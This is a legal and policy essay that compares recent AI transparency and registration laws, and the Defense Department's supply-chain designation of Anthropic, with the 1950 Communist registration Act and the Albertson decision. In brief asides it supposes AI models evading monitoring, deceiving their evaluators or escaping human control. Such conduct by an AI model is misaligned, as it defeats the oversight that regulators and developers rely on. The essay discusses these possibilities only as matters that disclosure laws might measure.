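The main test of these rules for AI is a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. The suit challenges California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models, including the data's general sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Besides its free speech claim, xAI argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the Fifth Amendment claim.

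On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they would help people compare AI models. He rejected xAI's claim that the law was really meant to root out bias in training data, since it did not require disclosures about bias. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising. He said xAI might still win after a fuller hearing.

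xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the company asked the court on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision, and that the court had not published a ruling by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime. xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act on 9 April, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*.

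A narrow ruling in xAI's favour might affect only training data, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad one could also endanger the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". The Knight Institute's brief supporting California, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that the public needs more information about systems it increasingly depends on. The institute is a free speech organisation, yet it evidently does not regard every compelled disclosure as a threat to speech.

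The Ninth Circuit's ruling will not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois. The appeals court that covers New York has applied *Zauderer* broadly, including to labels on lamps containing mercury. New York's law may therefore be safer from a First Amendment challenge than California's, even though the two require nearly identical safety documents.

### Owners, safety frameworks and opinions about risk

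New York's rule that AI companies must disclose their owners' names should be the easiest of its requirements to defend. An investor who buys 6% of an AI company is usually trying to make money, and naming him does not reveal his politics. The state can also use the names to identify affiliated companies, and the 5% cut-off means that small shareholders are not named.

A charity that owned shares in a developer would be a harder case. If a charity that campaigns against military uses of AI held 8% of a developer, New York could reasonably ask for the charity's name. If the state then asked for the names of the charity's donors, it would be making the kind of demand that the Supreme Court struck down in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021).

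Requiring developers to publish a safety framework is a closer case. Much of a framework is factual, such as which tests a company runs and who can approve a release. The company also writes the policy itself and can say that it considers some risks remote. The Ninth Circuit's remark about existing moderation policies helps the state, as does the framework's connection with a product, since a hospital choosing a model would want to know how its developer tests it. But a developer without a framework has to write one on subjects the state has chosen, using the state's definition of catastrophic risk. The developer could compare this requirement with the assessments in *NetChoice*.

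Unlike a frontier developer's assessments, those in *NetChoice* concerned the effect of other people's speech on children, so a company that wanted to reduce the risk might have removed lawful material. A frontier developer assesses whether its software could help someone make a nerve agent or break into a power station, and requiring it to explain its precautions puts much less pressure on public debate. If a court applied *Central Hudson*, the law would probably survive, partly because developers have a right to redact. Under strict scrutiny, the result would be much less certain.

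A duty to state an opinion about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to defend. A state can ask a company how many times its model evaded monitoring in 500 trials, but asking whether the company believes its models might escape human control requires it to take a position on a question that divides AI researchers. A law that required every developer to warn of human extinction would be worse still, because it would force companies to express the state's opinion even if they reject it.

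The transparency reports that New York and California require fall between these examples, because the result of a risk assessment is often a judgement, such as "the risk is low". The laws do not tell the company which judgement to reach, so they are easier to defend than a compulsory warning. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements wherever they can. This is sound legal advice, but a regulator reading a list of test scores may not know which of them worried the company's own experts.

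### What happened to Communist groups in the 1950s

The Communist Party shrank quickly after Congress passed the 1950 Act, but it was already shrinking. In 1947 FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told Congress that the Party claimed 74,000 members. The FBI's count was about 54,000 early in 1950 and about 25,000 in 1953. By these figures, the Party lost roughly 27% of its members in the three years before the Act and 54% in the three years after it.

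Part of the difference had other causes. The country was at war in Korea. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the Party's leaders under the Smith Act, and the government began arresting the next rank of leaders. The Party also sent some organisers into hiding and dropped members it considered unreliable. Communists had been losing their jobs because of loyalty investigations and private blacklists since 1947. The Act's bans on jobs and passports had not yet taken effect, so any influence it had in these years came from fear of what might happen later.

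The Party's next collapse is even harder to blame on the Act. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes, and Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. Party membership fell from about 20,000 to well under 10,000 within two years. The registration order was at its weakest then, because the Supreme Court had sent it back to the Board in April 1956.

The Jefferson School of Social Science, a Marxist adult-education school in New York, had a similar history. About 5,000 people attended it at its height in the late 1940s. The Attorney General put it on a published list of subversive organisations in December 1947, the Board ordered it to register in 1955, and it closed in 1956. The registration case cost the school money and gave students a reason to stay away, but the 1947 listing had already given them one. By the time the school closed, many of its likely students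 were also leaving the Communist movement.

Donations are harder to trace than membership, because no organisation ever filed the accounts that the Act required. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens measured a more general fear in 1955, when they interviewed 2,451 social scientists at American colleges and found that nearly half were at least moderately apprehensive about political attacks on them. Their survey is good evidence that the period's pressures affected many people outside the Party, but it can't show how much the registration law contributed.

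The NAACP's case against Little Rock provides better evidence that disclosure alone can deter people. A woman who collected memberships in Arkansas testified that she usually signed up 150 to 200 people a year. After the city demanded names, she lost 100 to 150 of them, who said they would wait to see what happened with the ordinance. These were her own estimates, and Black residents of Arkansas in 1957 had unusually strong reasons to fear exposure. Still, the same people had joined the year before, and they gave the ordinance as their reason for waiting.

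### What AI developers have done so far

The frontier AI laws are too new to have produced comparable evidence, but there is some limited early evidence from the training-data law. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief whose signatories argue that xAI has also complied, without apparent harm. The signatories advocate for the law, and a company can comply by publishing very little. Popular AI points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator may still not be able to find out whether a model was trained on her drawings.

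Companies have made opposing predictions about disclosure rules. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice in July 2025, arguing that it would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe. Two months later Anthropic endorsed California's bill, saying that it would require what leading developers already did, and that without such a law competition might tempt them to disclose less. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so complying with the bill would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival without one.

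Disclosure duties could plausibly make companies less open. A developer that has to report the results of its risk assessments may run fewer of them, or choose tests that its model will pass. An engineer who thinks a model is deceiving its evaluators may hesitate to write that in an email if lawyers could later use it to show that the published report was misleading. A company might also redact more than it needs to, or keep a model's weights private to avoid the full report that releasing them would require.

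A drop in openness would not prove that the laws had caused it, however. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the decline came before California's law took effect. When Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, he cited safety and did not mention disclosure laws.

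Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the same companies' reports before and after each law took effect. They could count the tests and redactions in each report and calculate the share of results unfavourable to the company. With only about a dozen companies, they would probably detect a large change but miss a small one.

### Confidential reports and safe harbours

Confidentiality should reduce some of these effects. A company has less reason to soften an account of a near miss if competitors and journalists will never read it, as with New York's incident reports. But this works only if people trust the state to keep the information secret. In the California charity case, the trial court found that the attorney general's office had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms on its website. An expert witness accessed hundreds of thousands of other confidential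 documents by changing one digit in a web address. A similar leak of AI risk summaries could help an attacker as well as embarrass a company.

Developers may also fear being punished for an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong. A safe harbour, which protects people from punishment if they meet certain conditions, addresses this fear. California's law does not penalise a developer for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This should make it less risky for a company to publish a definite judgement instead of a vague one.

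Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation safety problems from pilots and others, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the American aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than a million reports, many of them about mistakes the regulator might otherwise never have discovered.

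New York keeps AI developers' incident reports confidential but offers no comparable protection from penalties, since a report can reach the attorney general. The legislature could add a safe harbour for near misses that a company reports promptly and did not cause deliberately. But a careless company could then avoid fines for repeated failures by reporting each one. The aviation regulator limits this by denying protection to pilots it has found in violation in the previous five years, and New York could set a similar condition for companies.

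## What an organisation loses by registering or by refusing

If a Communist organisation had registered in 1950, its members would have lost federal jobs, defence work and passports. The Communist Party postponed those losses for eleven years by refusing to register and going to court. New York gives AI developers the opposite incentive, because a large developer may not lawfully operate there until it files, and its staff lose nothing when it does. Other governments and agencies can harm a developer much more than New York's fines would. Most of their powers apply only when a model is dangerous or a rule has been broken, but in 2026 the US Defense Department excluded one company, Anthropic, by name.

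### The disabilities of 1950

U.S. Congress placed most of the losses on individuals and only a few on the organisation itself.

| Who was affected | What they lost | Type of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Non-elective federal jobs | Action and front |
| Members | Jobs at listed defence facilities | Action only |
| Members | The right to apply for or use a passport | Action and front |
| Federal employees and defence workers | The right to give the organisation money or services | Action and front |
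| Donors | Income-tax deductions for their gifts | Action and front |
| The organisation | Exemption from federal income tax | Action and front |

A registered organisation also had to label its mail and broadcasts as Communist.

The Secretary of Defense could list a factory, laboratory, railway, pier or power company as a defence facility if he found that national security required it. The management then had to post a notice for employees and applicants. A person who broke the rules on jobs or passports faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

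Some combinations of the rules were odd. A welder who belonged to a registered front could keep his job at a listed shipyard if he told his employer about his membership, but paying his dues was a crime. It was also a crime for a member of a front to apply for a passport, yet the Act did not forbid an official to give him one, because that ban covered only members of action organisations.

The tax rules would have mattered most to fronts that raised money as charities, because gifts to political parties were not deductible anyway.

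### Why two of the bans failed in court

In January 1962, three months after the order against the Party became final, the State Department told two leading Communists, Herbert Aptheker and Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, that it was revoking their passports. Aptheker edited a Party journal, and Flynn was the Party's chairman. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled for them 6 to 3.

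Justice Arthur Goldberg held that the freedom to travel abroad was part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that the passport ban restricted it far too broadly. The ban applied to any member who had notice that the Party was registered or under a final order, even if he did not know the Party's aims, disagreed with them, or had never done anything for the Party. It also applied regardless of where he wanted to go or why. Goldberg gave the examples of a member who wanted to visit a relative in Ireland and one who wanted to read rare manuscripts in Oxford.

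Justice Tom Clark dissented, arguing that Aptheker and Flynn were not innocent members of this kind. They ran the Party and knew its aims, so he would have upheld the ban as it applied to them. Goldberg replied that the Court could confine the statute to such people only by rewriting it, which was Congress's job.

The Supreme Court struck down the defence-job ban three years later, in *United States v. Robel* (1967). Eugene Robel was a machinist at a Seattle shipyard and a Party member. The Secretary of Defense listed the shipyard in August 1962, Robel kept working there, and in May 1963 the government charged him with a crime. He had apparently worked at the yard for more than ten years without hiding his membership. After his arrest he went straight back to work, which suggests that nobody was very worried about sabotage. As far as the Court could tell, he was the only person the government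 had prosecuted under this part of the Act.

Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for the Court in a 6 to 2 decision, relied on the First Amendment right of association. He said the law established guilt by association because it covered passive members, members who did not know of the Party's unlawful aims, and members who knew of them but disagreed. It also covered people whose jobs were not sensitive. Warren accepted that Congress could keep likely saboteurs out of sensitive defence work, but said it had to write a narrower law. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress did not have to wait for sabotage before keeping members of a foreign-controlled organisation out of defence plants.

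*Aptheker* would protect the staff of an AI company more than *Robel* would. A law denying passports to everyone who worked for a registered developer would almost certainly fail under *Aptheker*, since a cook in the company canteen has the same freedom to travel as anyone else. *Robel* would help less against a ban on certain jobs, because it rested on the right to join a political organisation, and people usually work for a software company to earn a living. An employee could still argue that the ban ignored what she knew and did, but a court might judge the ban more leniently.

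### What the Party gained by refusing

The Act gave an organisation no benefit for registering promptly. If the Party had registered by the original deadline of 23 October 1950, its members would have faced the disabilities almost immediately, apart from the short delay before officials could publish their names. The Party refused, and the order against it became final on 20 October 1961. The Supreme Court struck down the passport ban less than three years later and the defence-job ban about six years after the order became final.

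The delay gave members less than eleven years of freedom, however, because the government was already denying passports to Communists under other rules. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not authorised the State Department to refuse people passports because of their beliefs or associations. So the Party's appeals probably protected its members' right to travel mainly between June 1958 and October 1961. Members who wanted federal jobs gained even less, because the government's loyalty programme already excluded most of them.

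Refusing also kept the membership list from the government, which made the bans harder to enforce. But the Party had to pay its lawyers, and after 1961 the organisation and its members faced criminal penalties for not registering. Even a Communist who thought the Party was certain to lose in court would have done better to refuse.

### New York's fines for not filing

A developer gains nothing comparable by refusing to file in New York. It cannot lawfully operate in the state without filing, so a company that wants to sell to Manhattan banks has a good reason to file.

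The fine for not filing is small. Under the law published by the New York State Senate, the oversight office can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, after giving notice and holding a hearing:

$1,000 × 365 = $365,000 a year

$365,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.073%

The second line uses the lowest revenue that makes a company a large frontier developer, so the fine would be a smaller share of any other large developer's revenue. A company would owe $1 million only after 1,000 days, or almost three years, without filing. The office can also collect any unpaid share of its costs, so a company does not save that money by refusing to file.

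For more serious failures, the attorney general can seek larger fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines cover failing to publish or submit a required safety document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework. Even $3 million is 0.6% of $500 million. A developer that saved $20 million by skipping its promised tests would still save money after paying one maximum fine.

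The prohibition on operating could matter more than the daily fine. Section 1428 does not authorise an order shutting a company down, but it leaves other penalties available. A general New York law also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from persistently acting illegally. The attorney general might use it against a developer that chose to pay $1,000 a day rather than register, though nobody has yet tested that.

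Congress may replace this arrangement with a federal one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated 22 July, lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the member introducing it. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has published the text on her website. The bill's registration clause closely follows New York's, including the rules on owners, but the fine is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

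The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a company just above both thresholds, a year's fines would equal about 22% of its average annual revenue but 1.1% of its average annual spending on AI. The company would probably notice the fine, but its investors could afford it.

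The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. This would probably displace much of New York's law, although "new" may not cover duties that already exist.

### Powers to stop a model

The European Union can do more to a developer than New York can. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider, and can accept binding commitments instead of taking further action.

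A provider that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company of about that size, the maximum European fine would be roughly 41 times as large a share of revenue as a year of New York's daily fines.

In the EU, a large model falls into the regulated class, but the Commission can restrict its access to the market only if the provider has breached its duties or the model itself raises a serious concern. A provider can therefore avoid a restriction by following the rules and fixing any problems, without making its model smaller.

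The FRONTIER Act would create a similar American power for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to identify the model, describe the circumstances that made it dangerous and state what would end the restriction. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

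The procedure is much faster than the one the Subversive Activities Control Board used:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer must normally have had a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide.
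3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, or 7 days after the decision if that comes sooner.
4. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order only by making a new finding on current facts.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order normally stays in force during the case.

Suppose a company receives a provisional order on 1 March and asks for a hearing the next day. If the Secretary takes the full 30 days and upholds the order on 1 April, it will lapse on 8 April unless a final order replaces it. This limits the harm from a mistake. During those weeks, however, the company could seek court review of the provisional order only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional. The court could later set aside a final order if the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which is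 a fairly deferential standard.

A company that violated an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are for disobeying an order about a particular model, so a researcher who worked for the company and obeyed the order would lose nothing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning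 regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control.

Sacks has a point about fixed costs. Anthropic can afford to support evaluators in its offices more easily than a company with a tenth of its revenue can, so requiring them at every company would protect the largest firms. The waiting period, by contrast, would most disadvantage the company with the strongest model. If the length of task that AI models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported, a competitor's models could become able to complete tasks about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long while the leader waited. Congress could answer part of the objection by applying the expensive duties only to the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act does this by requiring a licensed outside assessor only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

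### How the Defense Department came to designate Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a power over its suppliers that is unrelated to registration. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the events in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and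 that lawmakers had not anticipated surveillance by AI when they wrote existing law.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, and might also use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

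Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

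The 1950 Act similarly barred federal employees and defence workers from giving money or services to a registered Communist organisation, which cut the organisation off from people who depended on the government. Congress had written that rule into a statute, whereas Lin found that the law Hegseth relied on in the case before her did not authorise him to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

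The formal paperwork followed on 3 March and reached Anthropic the next day. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it faced two designations under two statutes and had to challenge them in different courts. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology more widely.

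The department's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and asked for a role in approving operations. He thought it had grown further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press and one of its leaders questioned how the military had used Claude.

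### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic lost in Washington but won in California, where Judge Lin in March temporarily blocked the designation challenged in her court and on 27 August ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused section 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

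The evidence about sabotage was weak. No one disputed that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and the department could test each new model before using it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. They relied instead on a lack of trust, based partly on Anthropic's public criticism. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This makes it difficult to believe that he expected Amodei to sabotage American weapons.

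Lin accepted that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer also argued in Washington that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could decline to buy it. Declining to buy would have ended the dispute over contract terms without calling the company a security risk.

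The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the department. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had offered evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions.

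The court then ruled 2 to 1 against Anthropic on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude created a risk covered by the statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

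The wording of the two statutes may explain part of the disagreement. The 2018 law refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the department did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. A military department also has a legitimate reason to avoid a supplier whose conditions it finds unworkable, and courts usually hesitate to second-guess such decisions in wartime. But if a disagreement over contract terms is enough to show a risk of sabotage, the Secretary could use the law against almost any supplier that bargained hard. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

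Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

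The designation under the 2018 law stands for now, despite Lin's ruling on the other designation. Unlike the Communist Party, Anthropic has had to bear the penalty while it fights the case, and has done so since March.

### Restrictions on a model and restrictions on a company

One way to compare these measures is to ask what sets each restriction off and what would end it.

| Measure | What triggers it | What ends it |
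|---|---|---|
| 1950 bans on jobs and passports | Membership of a registered organisation, or of one under a final order | Leaving, or cancellation of the registration or order |
| New York's ban on operating | Large size and no current statement | Filing and paying |
| EU restriction on a model | A breach of duties, or a serious risk found in an evaluation | Compliance, or commitments the Commission accepts |
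| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk from an identified model | Expiry, or removal of the risk |
| Anthropic's designation | The Secretary's finding that the supplier is a risk | A decision by the department or a court |

When an order restricts a model, its developer can try to fix the problem that led to the order. If a model helped testers design a pathogen, for example, the developer could add safeguards, repeat the test and ask the Secretary of Commerce to lift the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days and lift the order if the imminent risk no longer existed. In the meantime, the company could keep selling its other models, unless they were derived from the restricted one.

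Anthropic's designation covered its products generally, including those of its subsidiaries and affiliates. Better test results for Claude would not clearly have removed it, since the department did not base its decision on a failed test. Anthropic could perhaps have avoided the designation by changing its conduct and accepting the contract terms. But in his memorandum, Michael also counted Anthropic's statements to the press, and a company can change those without making its software safer. The Board's test had the same fault in 1950, when a group's agreement with Moscow counted as evidence of Soviet control.

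The ban on bills of attainder restrains legislatures, so it does not cover the Defense Department, which is part of the executive. Anthropic had to rely instead on free speech, due process and the limits in the two procurement statutes.

Congress has also created a list of companies that resembles the 1950 register more closely. The Secretary of Defense must publish the names of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States every year, and since June 2026 the department has generally been barred from signing contracts with them. A company's listing depends largely on its ties to a foreign government, as the Communist Party's status did under the 1950 Act. The drone maker DJI challenged its listing, arguing that it lacked evidence and due process. In August, Garcia (2026), writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld part of a lower court's ruling against the company, reversed the rest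 and sent the case back. A Chinese AI developer on this list could lose contracts no matter how safe its models were.

The White House has taken a gentler approach to named companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They signed the voluntary accord on 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit. A company that broke its promise would not lose a legal right under the accord, but it might still worry about offending an administration that buys AI and can exclude suppliers. Calling the accord "voluntary" may therefore overstate a company's freedom to refuse.

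The FRONTIER Act would only partly limit informal pressure of this kind. It would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Defense Department gave a different reason for excluding Anthropic, a risk to the department's own supply chain, so the clause would probably not have prevented the exclusion. To close that gap, Congress would also have to amend the procurement laws, for instance by requiring evidence of a technical weakness or an actual attempt at sabotage before the department could designate an American supplier a supply-chain risk.

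## Compulsory registration of members and the Albertson decision

If the Communist Party refused to register, the Act required its executive officer and secretary to register on its behalf. If nobody did so, section 8 required every member to register individually. In *Albertson*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not force members to register, because of their Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination.

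### How the duty passed to members

*Public Law 81-831* (U.S. Congress, 1950), the official text of the Act, gave the organisation 30 days from the date of the final order to register and its members 60. The Party's deadline was therefore 19 November 1961, and its members' deadline was 19 December. Anyone who joined later had 30 days from joining. If the Party had registered but left some members off its list, those who knew of the omission would have had 60 days to report themselves.

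A member who paid his dues but never went to a meeting had the same duty to register as the Party's leaders. Before the government could punish him for not registering, the Attorney General had to bring a case against him personally, prove to the Board that he was a member, and defend the Board's order if he appealed.

This made section 8 a poor way to discover unknown Communists, because the government needed evidence that someone was a member before it could order him to register. SNAC's *United States. Subversive Activities Control Board*, an archival history of the agency, records that the Board began hearing cases against members in 1962 and that most of those members were well-known Party leaders.

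### The two forms and the penalties

The Justice Department wrote two forms for members, and the U.S. Supreme Court reproduced both at the end of its opinion in *Albertson*. Form IS-52a was a single sentence in which the signer registered as a member of a named Communist-action organisation, with spaces for a signature, a date and an address. Form IS-52 was longer and covered:

- the name of the organisation
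- the member's name, and any other names he had used in the past ten years
- his date and place of birth
- his home and business addresses
- any office he had held in the organisation in the past year, and its duties

The instructions required members to answer every item and included a warning that a wilful lie or material omission was itself a crime. A member therefore could not protect himself by leaving the incriminating parts of the form blank.

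Members faced the same penalty as the Party's officers, up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine for each day they failed to register. For 30 days the maximum was 150 years and $300,000, as Justice Black had calculated in 1961, but this covered only the first form. Lawyers on both sides of *Albertson* assumed that failing to file IS-52 was a single further offence, not one for each day, which would add another five years and $10,000. The Court mentioned this assumption in footnote 9 but did not say whether it was right.

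The penalties for failing to register were badly out of proportion to others in the same Act, even if no judge was likely to impose a 150-year sentence. A member who refused to register for three days risked fifteen years in prison, while the maximum for conspiring to help set up a foreign-controlled dictatorship in the United States, an offence under section 4, was ten years.

### Why the claim was ripe in 1965

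The Board ordered two members, William Albertson and Roscoe Proctor, to register, and both claimed the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1964), the D.C. Circuit upheld the orders without deciding whether the privilege applied. The judges thought the claim was not yet "ripe", meaning the dispute had not developed far enough for a court to settle. On this view, the two men had to refuse to register, wait for the government to prosecute them, and raise the privilege as a defence.

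The D.C. Circuit was following the Supreme Court's 1961 decision in the Communist Party's own case. The Party had claimed the privilege against self-incrimination for officers it did not name. The majority thought the question might never arise, because the Party might register, its officers might not claim the privilege, or the Attorney General might accept their claims if they did.

All of this was settled by 1965. The Party had not registered, and the 60 days had passed. Albertson and Proctor had claimed the privilege in their answers to the Attorney General, declined to testify before the Board, and claimed it again in court. The Attorney General had rejected the claim every time.

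In *Albertson v. SACB*, decided on 15 November 1965, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8 to 0 for the two men, with Justice Byron White taking no part. Justice William Brennan wrote that making them wait for a prosecution would take away the protection they sought. They would have to choose between incriminating themselves and letting the penalties mount up, without knowing which choice the law allowed. Brennan also thought Congress had meant members to get an answer to all their objections before they faced a criminal trial, because a Board order became final only after court review.

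Government lawyers conceded much of this but argued that it was too early to object to particular questions, because the Attorney General might change the forms or accept incomplete ones. Brennan replied that the two men had to comply with the forms as they stood.

The government also suggested that Albertson's case was moot because the Party had reportedly expelled him. The Party expelled him after FBI agents planted a forged letter in 1964 that made him look like an informer. The Court did not have to decide this question, because Proctor was under an identical order.

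### What a signature would have admitted

The Smith Act made it a felony to belong to an organisation that advocated the violent overthrow of the government, if the member knew of that aim. In 1961, on the same day that it upheld the order requiring the Communist Party to register, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction under this clause of Junius Scales, a Party organiser in North Carolina. The prosecution had to show that he was an active member who knew about the Party's violent aims and intended to bring them about. Membership was therefore an essential element of the crime, though not enough for a conviction on its own.

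Form IS-52a would have given prosecutors that part in the member's own handwriting. The longer form's question about offices and duties could have helped them show that his membership was active. Brennan also cited the conspiracy offence in section 4(a) of the 1950 Act.

The Court required Albertson and Proctor to show only that their answers might serve as evidence against them or lead investigators to such evidence, not that the forms alone could convict them. The justices had already applied this rule to witnesses in December 1950, less than three months after the Act became law, when they held that Patricia Blau could refuse to tell a grand jury about her connections with the Party. Brennan saw no reason to treat questions on a government form differently from questions put to a witness.

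### The tax return that a bootlegger should have filed

The government's best precedent was *United States v. Sullivan* (1927). Manly Sullivan had made money from illegal liquor and filed no income tax return, because the return would have revealed his business. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, saying he should have filed the return and used it to object to any question he had a right not to answer. Government lawyers argued that Albertson and Proctor could have done the same with form IS-52.

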